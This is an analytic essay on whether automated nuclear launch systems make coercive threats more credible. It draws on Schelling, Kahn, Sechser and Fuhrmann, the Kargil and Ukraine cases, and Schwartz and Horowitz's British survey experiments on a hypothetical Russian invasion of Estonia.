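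The danger has to be real. In another of Schelling's examples, people will probably not believe a man who threatens to tip over a boat and drown everyone in it, but he will be more convincing if he starts rocking it. A government can create a similar risk by sending troops into a disputed area, raising the alert level of its forces or introducing a new kind of weapon into a limited war. If the target refuses to yield and no war follows, the threat has not become empty, because the action still carried a risk of war.

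The idea still influences debates about current crises. Seibt (2026) suggests that a threat that leaves something to chance could make deterrence hold in the Taiwan Strait, but warns that the strategy is precarious because it relies on Chinese leaders' calculations and assumptions.

A small risk of a nuclear strike can be enough to make a target yield. Suppose the target would lose 10 units of whatever it values by yielding and 200 in a nuclear strike. If defiance carries a 5 percent chance of a strike, the expected loss from defying is also 10, so any higher chance makes yielding the better choice. Schelling writes this minimum chance as 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is how much worse a strike is than yielding, divided by what the target would save by defying safely. Here a strike is 190 worse than yielding and safe defiance saves 10, so *X* is 19 and the formula also gives 5 percent.

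Schelling had two reasons to keep the risk close to that minimum. First, even a frightening enough threat can fail, because the message may not get through or the target may want something different from what the threatener supposed. A small chance of disaster is then much better than a certainty. Second, disaster can come before the target has had time to comply. Schelling imagines a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver accelerates and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. They could both die in a crash while the hitchhiker is still working out what the driver wants.

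Time matters most when the aim is compellence. To deter a target, a leader can set up a danger that begins only if the target acts. To make a target withdraw from territory it already holds, the leader may have to start the danger and keep it going until the target leaves. Schelling's example is a 1 percent risk of disaster each week. If the weekly risks are independent, the total risk is almost 10 percent over ten weeks and about 41 percent over a year. The leader faces the same risk, so it must be low enough for him to bear until the target has had time to comply.

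Schelling wrote that the ideal device for this purpose would be "a little black box" with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel would spin once a day, with a known chance of setting off total war, until the other side met his demands. He would show the Russians that he couldn't stop it. He added in a footnote that a more automatic device may be less risky, because an opponent has less reason to hold out and test the threatener's nerve. The box combines both ways around the limit on audience costs, because war would come by chance and the leader couldn't call off the danger.

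### The machine that Kahn did not want

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the American research organisation RAND, also published a thought experiment about an automatic device in 1960, but he used it to show where this way of thinking went wrong. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a magazine reprint of part of his book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes a $10 billion device that could destroy all human life. It would sit thousands of feet underground, with a computer connected to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the computer would set it off.

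A Hudson Institute paper lists the six qualities by which Kahn judged deterrents: they should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine is clearly frightening and inexorable. It is also persuasive, because an attacker can't hope that the victim's nerve will fail. It is cheap compared with American defence spending, which Schelling a few years later put at 50 billion dollars a year. Kahn said that, apart from technical problems such as coding errors, it would seem to be the ideal way to deter a direct attack.

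Kahn rejected the machine because it was "not sufficiently controllable". A deterrent can fail, and if this one failed it would kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene. He thought that letting the country's leaders control the machine would not solve the problem, because nobody would want to spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals that kind of power over the whole world. He had once worried that some colonel would write an official requirement for the device, but everyone he discussed it with thought it unacceptable.

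A second version, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, is closer to the threats that Schwartz and Horowitz study. Its computer would monitor world affairs and destroy the world if the Soviet Union broke any rule in a published code. In principle, the machine could deter an attack on the United States, severe aggression against other countries, and even minor provocations. Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine and publish its own code, and that the first rule in each code would probably forbid the other side from building one. If both sides built the machine anyway, neither could back down, like the two drivers who throw out their steering wheels at the same time.

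Kahn also imagined a less extreme Homicide Pact Machine, under which each side would automatically destroy the other if deterrence failed. It has many of the same drawbacks as his first machine, though policymakers might find it easier to accept because their own weapons would not kill them. An automated system connected to an ordinary nuclear arsenal resembles one side of this pact. It need not threaten all human life, and its owner could program it to fire a single weapon. It is therefore more controllable than Kahn's first machine, but once someone has switched it on, there may still be no one who can make the final decision.

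### Removing the last human choice

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the usual ways of strengthening a nuclear threat all leave the final decision to a person. A leader who has made a public threat can still back down and accept the embarrassment. Forces on high alert still need an order. Pre-delegation passes the decision to an officer who may worry less about retaliation than the president does, but the officer can also refuse. Barring mechanical failure, the target can therefore hope that whoever makes the decision will be sensible.

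An automated launch system can remove a leader's decision about whether to launch. Unless its programmers program it to account for the consequences, the computer will follow its instructions even if the result is national suicide. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Reiter's remark that "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal", and conclude that an automated threat should, on average, be more credible than the same threat from a leader who keeps the decision for himself. If so, it should also be more effective, because the target has more reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

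Schwartz and Horowitz claim only that automation makes a nuclear threat more believable, since people still have to build the system and switch it on. Whether a leader would do so is a separate question, and Reiter thinks states avoid limiting their own future choices. The argument requires only that the target think there is some chance the system is real and active. Schwartz and Horowitz add that an automated threat may give the target's leaders a better excuse for yielding, because they can tell their public that the situation has changed.

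The machine can frighten the target in two ways, which don't always reinforce each other. It may be very likely to fire if the target crosses the line, which ties its owner's hands. It may also fire by mistake, which creates the shared risk that brinkmanship depends on. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could make the target more willing to back down, but this is true only if backing down would make an accident less likely.

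### The target's calculation

The numbers here are invented to illustrate the argument. As before, the target loses *V* = 10 by yielding and *C* = 200 from a nuclear strike. A human leader will order a strike with probability *h* = 0.03 if the target defies him, and will not strike if it yields. The target believes with probability *q* that an automated system is switched on. That system will fire with probability *r* = 0.9 if the target defies the threat, and with probability *a* = 0.02 if it yields.

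Without a machine, the expected loss from defying is 0.03 × 200, or 6. Yielding costs 10, so the target resists.

Once the target thinks there may be a machine, defiance has an expected loss of [*qr* + (1 − *q*)*h*] × *C*. Yielding costs *V* plus *qaC*, because the machine might fire anyway. The target therefore yields when

[*qr* + (1 − *q*)*h* − *qa*] × *C* > *V*.

With these numbers, the target changes its decision if it believes the chance that the machine is on, *q*, is above about 2.4 percent. The human leader's threat already accounts for a loss of 6, so the machine has to add only 4. That is about 2.4 percent of the 170 it would add if the target were certain that it was on. The 170 reflects a rise in the chance of a strike after defiance from 3 to 90 percent, with a small deduction for the risk that remains after obedience.

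The required belief is so low partly because the target was already close to yielding. Even if the human threat had no credibility, the required belief would be only about 5.7 percent. The amount the target would lose by yielding matters much more. If that loss were 50 instead of 10, the required belief would be about 26 percent. If it were 180, the target would resist even if it were certain that the machine was on. A government may therefore give up a minor interest because of a machine it thinks is probably a bluff, but still fight for its survival when it knows the machine is real.

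The example leaves out a lot. It assumes that the target can only defy or obey, though the target might also look for a way to act without setting off the sensors. It also assumes that leaders weigh small probabilities consistently, but nobody could reliably tell a 2 percent chance that a secret system is active from a 3 percent chance. The example does show that the possibility of a machine can affect a target's decision even if the target doesn't think the machine is likely to exist.

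The risk that the machine will fire even if the target obeys has the opposite effect, because the higher that risk is, the less the target gains by obeying. In the table, only that risk increases, and all the other numbers stay the same.

| Chance that the machine fires if the target obeys | Belief in the machine needed before the target yields |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 29% |
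| 84% | 67% |
| More than 85% | No belief is enough |

The threat fails as the chance that the machine fires if the target obeys (*a*) approaches the chance that it fires if the target resists (*r*). If the machine has a 90 percent chance of firing either way, the target makes a concession by obeying but is no safer. It might as well resist, or try to destroy the system before it fires. An unreliable machine can be terrifying and still be useless for coercion, because the target has to believe that obeying will protect it.

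Small improvements in safety matter much less to the target. Cutting the risk of a launch after the target obeys from 2 percent to zero lowers the required belief only from about 2.4 to 2.3 percent. A 2 percent risk is enormous for everyone who might die in an accidental launch, but removing it would make the threat only slightly more effective.

### The trouble with an off-switch

An override that lets someone cancel a launch would make an automated system safer, but it could also make the threat less believable. If sensors mistook a civilian aircraft for an attack, an officer or the president could stop the launch. The leader could use the same override after the target had really defied him. He would then face the choice that originally made his threat doubtful, and the target could expect him to choose survival.

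An automated system that people can almost always stop is little more threatening than a leader who has to give the order himself. Suppose the off-switch stops half of all launches, whether or not the target has obeyed. In the example, the target must then see about a 4.9 percent chance that the system is on before it yields, up from 2.4 percent. If the switch stops nine launches in ten, an accidental launch after the target obeys is a tenth as likely as it would be with no switch, but the required chance rises to about 34 percent. If the switch stops 95 percent of launches, the target resists even when it is certain that the system is on.

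In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, for which Schelling advised the director, the doomsday machine has no off-switch because its credibility depends on an "irrevocable decision-making process which rules out human meddling". Real designers might well include an off-switch. In their first survey, Schwartz and Horowitz told people that a computer would make the final decision. They left that statement out of the second, partly because a real system could have an override.

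A leader might try to have both safety and credibility by keeping the switch secret. The target would then have to guess whether it existed, and would probably suspect that it did, since any sensible government would want one. To prove that there was no switch, the leader might have to reveal how the system worked. Schelling noticed a similar difficulty with weapons, where evidence that a threat is real can also help an enemy find a defence against it. Details of the sensors and communication links might show the target how to disable or deceive them.

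The best switch for coercion would stop a launch only when the target had obeyed. Schelling's black box requires something like this, because it runs until the other side has met his demands. But either a person or the machine has to decide whether the demands have been met. A person can prevent a war by falsely reporting obedience, and the target can count on that. If the machine decides, it needs sensors and rules that can detect obedience. This may be fairly simple if the demand is to keep aircraft on the ground, but it is much harder if the demand is to withdraw an army or stop supplying weapons, and a mistake could cause a nuclear strike on a country that had already given in.

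## How could automated threats help a state that wants to seize territory?

An automated launch system could help a state seize land from a small neighbour by keeping out the neighbour's allies, which may be a greater threat to the invader than the neighbour's own army. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) imagine Russia invading Estonia or Poland and threatening to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervenes. Both countries belong to NATO, so Russia would be trying to make the other members break their promise, in Article 5 of the NATO treaty, to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

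### Seizing the land before making the threat

The invader first has to take the land quickly. If Russian troops held the Estonian capital before NATO had agreed on a response, the alliance could only try to reverse the invasion by attacking troops already in place. Strategists call this kind of quick seizure a *fait accompli*.

The invader then announces that a computer will launch nuclear weapons if anyone intervenes, and says what counts as intervention. In the scenario that Schwartz and Horowitz put to British politicians and members of the public, the trigger is NATO's use of missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. The invader would benefit from stopping its advance after the announcement, because the allies have less reason to risk a nuclear war if they think the fighting is nearly over.

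The allies are now like the army in Schelling's example whose enemy has cut off its own retreat by burning a bridge. The invader has already made its move, and the allies have the last clear chance to avoid disaster. They may doubt that a Russian president would risk Moscow to keep Estonia, but that doubt is less reassuring if he has left the decision to a computer.

Even without automation, nuclear weapons can protect a conventional attack. The political scientists Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, note that a state can use nuclear threats to deter its opponent from using nuclear weapons, which makes the state more willing to use its conventional forces. Automation is supposed to strengthen this protection against opponents who think the invader would never dare to launch.

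The choice of trigger is difficult for the invader. A system that reacts only to missiles and strike aircraft leaves the allies free to send weapons, impose a blockade or perhaps even move in ground troops. A broader trigger would rule out more of these responses, but the sensors would have to recognise them, and ordinary military activity near a war zone would be more likely to set off a launch by mistake.

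### An attack that looks like deterrence

The invader's threat looks like deterrence because it is meant to stop the allies from doing something they have not yet done. But it would also require NATO to abandon an existing policy, Article 5, at least in part. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore say that the threat could count as either deterrence or compellence, depending on the observer. An observer who starts from the situation before the invasion sees a demand for a large concession, while one who starts from the day after sees a government defending what it holds. The invader moves quickly to try to make the second view seem natural.

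This could help the invader because compellence is generally harder than deterrence. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that giving in is embarrassing, that people defending the status quo tend to be more determined than people trying to change it, and that a concession can leave a state less able to resist the next demand. If the demand is only to stay out, the victim's allies can comply by doing nothing, without signing a treaty or withdrawing any troops. But doing nothing would be very conspicuous for governments that had promised to fight, so a victim without a defence treaty would be a more promising target.

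Researchers who classify historical cases have the same difficulty. Downes and Glaser list Pakistan's threats in the Kargil War as deterrence, although Pakistan had started the war. They count the Soviet Union's pressure on West Berlin in 1958 and 1961 as compellence, although Soviet leaders spoke only of retaliating if the West used nuclear weapons first. They do so because Moscow demanded a change and set events in motion that could leave the West with nuclear escalation as its best option. An invader of Estonia would similarly create the danger to win a concession.

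Schwartz and Horowitz expect automation to make both deterrent and compellent threats more credible, so the distinction matters little to the theory. It matters more for the evidence, because the largest studies of nuclear coercion deal mainly with compellence.

### Why sceptics expect the threat to fail

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann are the leading sceptics about nuclear coercion. In *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter of their book on the subject, they argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for taking things. A nuclear weapon might destroy the city that the attacker wants, whereas an army can occupy it. Using one would also carry serious risks for the attacker, because other states might impose sanctions, form alliances against it or build nuclear weapons of their own. A state trying to gain something rarely has enough at stake to justify those risks, whereas a state fighting for survival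 might.

They tested this argument on 210 compellent threats between 1918 and 2001, in which a state demanded a change in the status quo and threatened military force if the target refused. A threat counted as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded in 20 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for challengers without them. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent.

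These raw figures could mislead if nuclear states tended to make harder demands or face stronger opponents, so Sechser and Fuhrmann used a statistical model that accounted for conventional military power, the stakes, past conflict and signs of resolve. They estimated that the chance of success was 29 percent for a nuclear challenger and 41 percent for a non-nuclear one, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also found no nuclear advantage when they used the number of warheads a state had instead of whether it had any. They still found none when they counted threats as successful even if the target met only some of the demands or the challenger used limited force.

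Two of the failures on their list involve land that another state had just seized. In 1982 Britain demanded that Argentina leave the Falkland Islands, and in 1990 the United States and Britain demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait. Neither occupier had nuclear weapons, yet both refused to leave until they were forced out. Seizing land first does seem to leave the other side with the task of compelling a withdrawal, but neither invader kept the land.

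*Stalemates* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2017), another chapter of the book, considers a question closer to the Estonian example: whether states could seize land and then use nuclear weapons to deter anyone from taking it back. In the 348 territorial disputes it covers, from between 1919 and 1995, nuclear powers were no more likely than other states to gain disputed territory after using force.

The nuclear taboo is another reason for scepticism. It is a widespread expectation that states will not use nuclear weapons and that any state that does will suffer for it. *Nuclear Shibboleths* distinguishes explanations of non-use based on fear of retaliation from those based on moral restraint. Fear or moral restraint might stop a leader from switching on an automated system, though neither would stop the computer from launching. The state would also still face other countries' anger after a launch.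 Automation might therefore make the threat more believable without reducing the consequences of carrying it out.

### What the statistics can miss

Nuclear weapons could be useful for coercion even if nuclear and non-nuclear states succeed equally often, because nuclear states may use their advantage to demand more. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva illustrates the reasoning with conventional power. Suppose strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and each group succeeds half the time. The strong states gain three times as much.

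Sechser and Fuhrmann looked for this kind of bias. They treated demands over territory or leadership as high-stakes, and found that these made up 51 percent of nuclear states' demands, compared with 72 percent of other states' demands. Many of the failed demands were also fairly small, such as the release of American hostages. This makes it less likely that harder demands explain the result, although the territory category gives little indication of how much territory a challenger wants. Reviewers in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* added that ambitious or endangered states are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which could also bias the comparison.

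A more serious problem for judging automated threats is that, by Downes and Glaser's count, only six of the fifty compellent threats that nuclear-armed states made in this data included a nuclear threat. The results are therefore better evidence about owning nuclear weapons than about threatening to use them. The data set also leaves out demands by states already at war with their targets, and an invader might make its automated threat during a war.

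Matthew Kroenig, the best-known proponent of nuclear coercion, used different data and reached a different conclusion. According to Downes and Glaser, he compared 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more nuclear weapons was more likely to prevail. He argues that this side is willing to run greater risks because it can do more damage. He developed the argument in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), and David Logan disputed it in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022). Downes and Glaser doubt that superiority matters when both sides have large forces that could survive an attack, as Russia and the United States do. They also found nuclear compellent threats in only 17 percent of Kroenig's cases.

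Even if Kroenig is right about superiority, an automated system would not give an invader that advantage, because it adds no warheads. Any advantage from the system would have to come from brinkmanship. Robert Art and Kelly Greenhill reviewed the research on compellence in 2018 and concluded that nuclear compellence can succeed but is difficult and dangerous.

Downes and Glaser tried to count only real nuclear compellent threats, and found ten since 1945. Three plausibly succeeded: the American threat to drop more atomic bombs on Japan in 1945, the American threat over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. None of these allowed a state to keep land it had just seized. But Downes and Glaser classify threats like Pakistan's as deterrence, so their list largely leaves out the kind of threat an invader of Estonia would make.

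The 1969 case supports part of the argument for automation. After Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet border patrol, Moscow wanted China to resume border talks. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on models of Chinese nuclear sites, but China still refused to negotiate. In August, Soviet diplomats asked foreign governments and communist parties how they would react to a real strike on those sites, and the head of the CIA told reporters about these inquiries. Chinese leaders then ordered the evacuation of cities, and in October they agreed to talks.

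The Soviet arsenal had not changed much in those few months, but the Chinese had become much more afraid that Moscow would use it. A more credible threat can therefore change a target's decision. But China only agreed to talk and then gave up nothing in the talks, so Sechser and Fuhrmann call the result a feeble success at best.

In a later published version of this work, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, Downes and Glaser argue that whether a nuclear threat works depends largely on whether the target expected it. Governments that enter a crisis knowing it could turn nuclear have usually decided the stakes are worth the risk. The outcome then depends on what each side learns about the other's determination during the crisis. A government that did not expect a nuclear threat has to reconsider, and may give in if the other side has a large nuclear advantage.

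An automated system might show an invader's determination, or surprise allies who had planned for a conventional war. But NATO would surely expect Russia to make a nuclear threat during an invasion of Estonia, and Russia does not have a large nuclear advantage over the alliance.

### Kargil and Ukraine

The Kargil War is the historical case closest to the invasion scenario, because Pakistan seized land first and relied on its nuclear weapons to keep it. India fought back, and Schwartz and Horowitz report that sceptics treat the war as a failed attempt at nuclear blackmail. The failure fits the sceptics' argument well, because India had lost its own land and so had a great deal at stake. The war is weaker evidence of whether an ally with no territory of its own to recover would have taken the same risk.

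An automated system might have made Pakistan's threat more believable, which could have helped Pakistan if India mainly doubted that it would use its nuclear weapons. But the land would have been no less important to India, and India could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. If India was prepared to fight despite the danger, the system would have added a serious risk of nuclear war without winning Pakistan the land.

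According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine*, Moscow tried to coerce Ukraine and deter the West with a mixture of force, information warfare and implicit nuclear threats. The threats did not make Ukraine give up, and Russia's nuclear arsenal did not protect even Russian territory from conventional attack. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an essay carried by Kritik Bakış, describes how Ukrainian agents hid attack drones in cargo trucks near air bases deep inside Russia in June 2025.

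The threats may have had more effect on NATO. Its members sent Ukraine tanks, missiles and ammunition, but did not join the war. Schwartz and Horowitz think Russia's nuclear threats may have helped prevent more direct intervention. It is hard to know how much the threats mattered, because NATO had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine and would have had good reasons to avoid a war with Russia even without them.

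The danger seemed greatest in the autumn of 2022, when Russian forces faced a devastating loss around Kherson. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century*, writes that nuclear risk had not been so prominent since the Cuban missile crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a New York Times report that US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons as high as 50 percent if its lines in southern Ukraine collapsed.

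The American estimate of even odds applied only to a collapse, so it isn't disproved by Russia not having used nuclear weapons. It also concerned a decision by Russia's leaders, without any automated system. If they were already that likely to use nuclear weapons to avoid a major defeat, automation would have added less credibility to their threats.

The estimate also suggests that a threat to protect land already taken can become more credible as the invader's losses grow. Schwartz and Horowitz think a government at a conventional disadvantage, or in a worsening position on the battlefield, might turn to nuclear coercion and automate its weapons. An invader might therefore introduce the system when its invasion was failing, instead of just after a quick success. By then it would have more to lose, but its opponents would also have better reason to think they could win.

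### The Dead Hand exchange of 2025

In the summer of 2025, US President Donald Trump cut Russia's deadline for ending its war against Ukraine from 50 days to 10. Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and now deputy chairman of the country's Security Council, replied on 28 July that every new ultimatum was a step towards war. On 31 July Trump told him to "watch his words", and Medvedev responded by mentioning the Dead Hand, according to RFE/RL's *Trump Orders Nuclear Submarines Near Russia After Medvedev's Doomsday Threats*.

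Medvedev's remark was partly a joke. He told Trump, in the English wording in TheBlaze's *Unintended consequences*, to remember his favourite films about "The Walking Dead" and how dangerous the Dead Hand could be, even though it was "non-existent in nature". He did not say that Russia had switched the system on or name any action that would trigger it.

On 1 August, Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "appropriate regions" in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. RFE/RL notes that he did not say whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. Lavikainen (2025), in *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, thinks that Trump probably meant ballistic missile submarines and that the order slightly improved their readiness. Some of these submarines are always on alert, so the public announcement mattered more than any change at sea.

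The Kremlin did not follow up on Medvedev's threat. On 4 August its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, urged caution in talking about nuclear weapons and noted that American submarines were always on alert (Shelton, *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row*, 2025). He also said that Vladimir Putin determined Russia's foreign policy and that Putin's position was what counted (Meduza, *Kremlin spokesman says everyone should be extremely cautious with nuclear rhetoric*, 2025). The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had already said that he did not regard Medvedev as a decision-maker.

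This is the closest recent case of a government figure using an automated system to frighten an opponent during a dispute over a war of conquest. It won no visible concession. The remark prompted a nuclear signal from the United States, and on 4 August Trump was still threatening sanctions if Russia did not end the war by that Friday. Lavikainen thinks the American response was useful because Russia must now expect that nuclear threats may bring a strong reaction.

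But the exchange was a poor test of the theory. Medvedev did not control the weapons, and the system he referred to was meant to retaliate after an attack on Russia. A threat from Putin, with a stated trigger and evidence that the system was active, would have been much more serious.

### Could the defender use a machine too?

The argument for automation applies whichever side started the war. NATO could in principle build a system that would launch if Russian troops crossed the Estonian border. Russia would then have the last clear chance to avoid a nuclear war. Such a system might help NATO a great deal, because a promise to start a nuclear war for an ally is the kind that de Gaulle doubted.

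Suppose an invader would gain 10 units of value by taking the land and lose 200 in a nuclear war. It should not invade if it thinks the chance of war is above about 5 percent, because 10 divided by 210 is 4.8 percent. A defender's system would therefore not have to seem very reliable to deter this invader. The advantage goes to the side that commits itself first and makes sure the other side knows. If NATO's system is already on, Russia would be too late to gain this advantage by announcing its own.

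The defender also tends to have more at stake, which weakens the invader's threat. Estonia could lose its independence, so it might resist even if it were certain that the machine was on.

An invader's automated threats are more likely to work against a divided alliance than against the country under attack. If Russia seized and kept land in Estonia, Britain or Portugal would lose much less than Estonia, although both would lose some of the protection that NATO gives them. The allies may also disagree among themselves. If one member's aircraft could set off a strike on another member's cities, the more reluctant governments would have a strong reason to hold back the others.

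The invader also has the advantage of needing its system for less time. It chooses when to seize the land, so it can switch the system on only when it needs protection. A defender that wants to prevent a surprise attack has to leave its system on for years. If a system had a 0.1 percent chance of launching by mistake each week, the total risk would be about 1 percent over a ten-week crisis and about 41 percent over ten years. The defender could wait to switch its system on until enemy troops gathered at the border, but it might then act too late or add danger to a crisis that would otherwise have passed.

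The defender's trigger may also be harder to design. Radar can detect a missile launch or a group of strike aircraft, but an invasion might begin with soldiers out of uniform or a small raid across the border. If the system ignored such actions, an invader could take the land in small steps, but if it responded to them, a minor incident could start a nuclear war.

Schwartz and Horowitz urge NATO countries not to automate nuclear launch. NATO already has a much safer tripwire in Estonia, where it stations a British-led force. Russia would probably have to fight those troops to take the country, which would make it harder for Britain to stay out. This commitment is weaker than an automatic launch because the British government would still have to choose its response, but a misread radar screen in Estonia could not start a nuclear war by itself.

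If both sides automated, neither would have a reliable way to win. Suppose Russia doubted that NATO's system was real and invaded. If the system worked, it would launch, and the strike could trigger Russia's own system. Russia's threat could not prevent NATO's launch, because it works only on people who can still decide to stay out of the war.

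## What did the experiments on British politicians and the public find?

As far as is publicly known, no state has switched on an automated launch system to protect an invasion, so no historical case shows whether the threat would work. Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain, two on the general public and one on Members of Parliament (MPs). Automating the threat made the public more convinced that Russia would use nuclear weapons. It made MPs less willing to defend Estonia, but no more convinced that Russia would act. The MPs' result fits poorly with the theory that a target yields because it believes the threat.

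In a survey experiment, researchers give people different versions of the same story and compare their answers. If they assign the versions at random and the groups are large, a clear difference in the answers should come from the difference in the text. Schwartz and Horowitz also preregistered their hypotheses, which means they recorded their predictions before collecting the data and couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

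### An invasion of Estonia in 2030

The story is set in 2030. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and the war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, with Russia holding large parts of the east but not Kyiv. Russia invades Estonia. The researchers specified these details so that participants in different groups would not imagine different wars, and they reminded all participants that Russia still has a large stockpile of nuclear weapons.

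Schwartz and Horowitz explain in the 2025 draft of their article that every respondent first read a vague warning. Putin tells NATO not to attack Russian forces in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft, and adds that Russian radar and satellites could detect such an attack. He does not mention using nuclear weapons. Respondents answered some questions and then read an alternative version of the story. In this version, Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at military or civilian targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. The researchers chose "at least one" because a threat to launch a huge number might seem too suicidal to believe.

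The explicit threat came in two forms. In the human-controlled form, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order to the Russian military. In the automated form, Putin also announces that the response will be completely automated, with a computer making the final decision instead of him. Russia's artificial intelligence systems will launch a nuclear weapon if its early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. The agencies confirm that he has given the order and that the system is on.

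These texts differ in more than who decides. The automated form includes a second public announcement, which could make it more embarrassing for Putin to back down. Its trigger also sounds broader, since the system reacts to the deployment of strike aircraft, not just their use against Russian troops. It also mentions artificial intelligence, and people might have reacted differently to a simple rule-based system like the Soviet one. These differences may account for part of the effect, though a real automated threat would probably have most of these features too.

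Schwartz and Horowitz made six predictions about how the automated threat would compare with the human-controlled one. People would think Russia more likely to use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line, and would be more willing to back down. They would also see Russia as more threatening, support military spending more and support nuclear disarmament less. Those three reactions would harm the aggressor, but only after it had benefited from the threat, because a frightened country takes years to rearm. The last prediction was that people would see a greater risk of Russia using nuclear weapons by mistake.

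To measure credibility, the researchers asked for the percentage chance that Russia would use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO countries used missiles or strike aircraft. To measure effectiveness, they asked how strongly people would support or oppose the UK joining other NATO forces in using those weapons, on a seven-point scale.

### What changed in the first public survey

The first study took place in September 2023, with 800 UK adults recruited through the online survey company Prolific. Quotas matched the sample to the census on sex, age and ethnicity. About 400 people read each form of the explicit threat.

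Respondents who read the automated version put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12.3 percentage points higher on average. If automation had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such surveys. The difference remained when Schwartz and Horowitz controlled for respondents' hawkishness, politics, education and gender.

Automation also made people less willing to cross Putin's line. The share who "strongly opposed" using missiles or strike aircraft was 20 percent after the automated threat and 10.9 percent after the human-controlled one. Overall support for using them changed less, staying between 42 and 47 percent. Much of the shift therefore seems to have come from people hardening their opposition, with relatively few supporters changing sides. That hardening might matter a good deal to a government worried about protest.

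The predictions of a backlash against the aggressor failed. Automating the threat did not significantly increase people's sense of threat from Russia or their support for military spending, and it did not significantly reduce support for disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that there was little room for change, because any explicit nuclear threat already left people alarmed and opposed to disarming. This is plausible, because explicit threats moved all three attitudes in the expected direction compared with the vague warning. An aggressor who has already made an explicit nuclear threat may lose little more goodwill by automating it, but one who goes straight from vague warnings to an automated threat would probably shift all three attitudes.

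Putin could gain much of the effect of an automated threat just by making his vague warning explicit, without building anything. After the vague warning, 35 percent of people thought that Russia was more likely than not to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat of either form, 56 percent did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. Explicit threats even made people less willing to take military action without missiles or strike aircraft, which the threats did not prohibit.

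The researchers had no room for a version in which Putin openly threatens a conventional attack. Some of the reaction to the explicit nuclear threats could therefore come from Putin naming a punishment at all, rather than from the punishment being nuclear.

### Belief explains only part of the reluctance

To check whether people backed down because they found the threat more credible, Schwartz and Horowitz used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate factor. They found that perceived credibility accounted for over 25 percent of the link between automation and willingness to back down.

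This figure is weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers could assign threats at random, but not beliefs. Someone who already dislikes the idea of fighting for Estonia may report a high chance of nuclear war partly to justify that dislike. Even if the estimate is accurate, it leaves up to three-quarters of the effect unexplained.

Fear of an accident is an obvious possible explanation for the rest. People who read the automated version gave an estimate more than 13 points higher for the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO did not cross the line.

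This fear does not seem to have given people a better reason to yield, though. Automation raised the perceived chance of a strike by about 12 points if NATO defied Russia, but it also raised the perceived chance of an accidental strike by about 13 points if NATO obeyed. So the protection people expected from obeying did not grow, and may have shrunk slightly.

Yet people did back down more. They may have recoiled from the more frightening story without comparing the risks at all. Or they may have thought an accident would become still more likely once NATO missiles and aircraft were in the air, which the question about accidents did not cover. The answers may also be too rough for this kind of subtraction, since few people have a considered view of how often a Russian computer would start a nuclear war by mistake. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations. If people did recoil,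 the experiment measured something closer to dread than to the calculation in Schelling's theory, and dread could fade or turn into anger during a long crisis.

### Softer wording, and a stray figure

In February 2024 Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the survey with about 1,060 people, again recruited through Prolific, but removed the sentences about who would make the final decision. The automated version still described a completely automated response, and the agencies still confirmed that the system was on.

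Removing those sentences also fixed a less obvious problem. In the first survey, the human-controlled text stated that Putin would launch immediately, then that he would decide "whether or not" to launch. The second statement may have weakened the human threat by suggesting that he could back down. Some of the 12-point gap could therefore have come from that wording instead of from automation.

The gap in credibility and the greater fear of accidents both persisted with the new wording. The effect on willingness to back down was in the predicted direction but was no longer statistically significant. The effect may still exist, because a survey can miss a small effect. But the evidence for the more important result, that the public would yield, comes mainly from the version with the stronger wording.

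The article describes the second survey's results mostly in words and puts the details in an appendix. In an August 2026 summary for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that automation made the British public "over 13 percentage points" more likely to believe Russia would launch. This doesn't match the first survey's 12.3 points. The figure is probably the second survey's result for credibility, since the sample they mention, over 1,000 citizens, fits that survey best. It could also be an average of both surveys, or a mix-up with the 13-point rise in fear of accidents.

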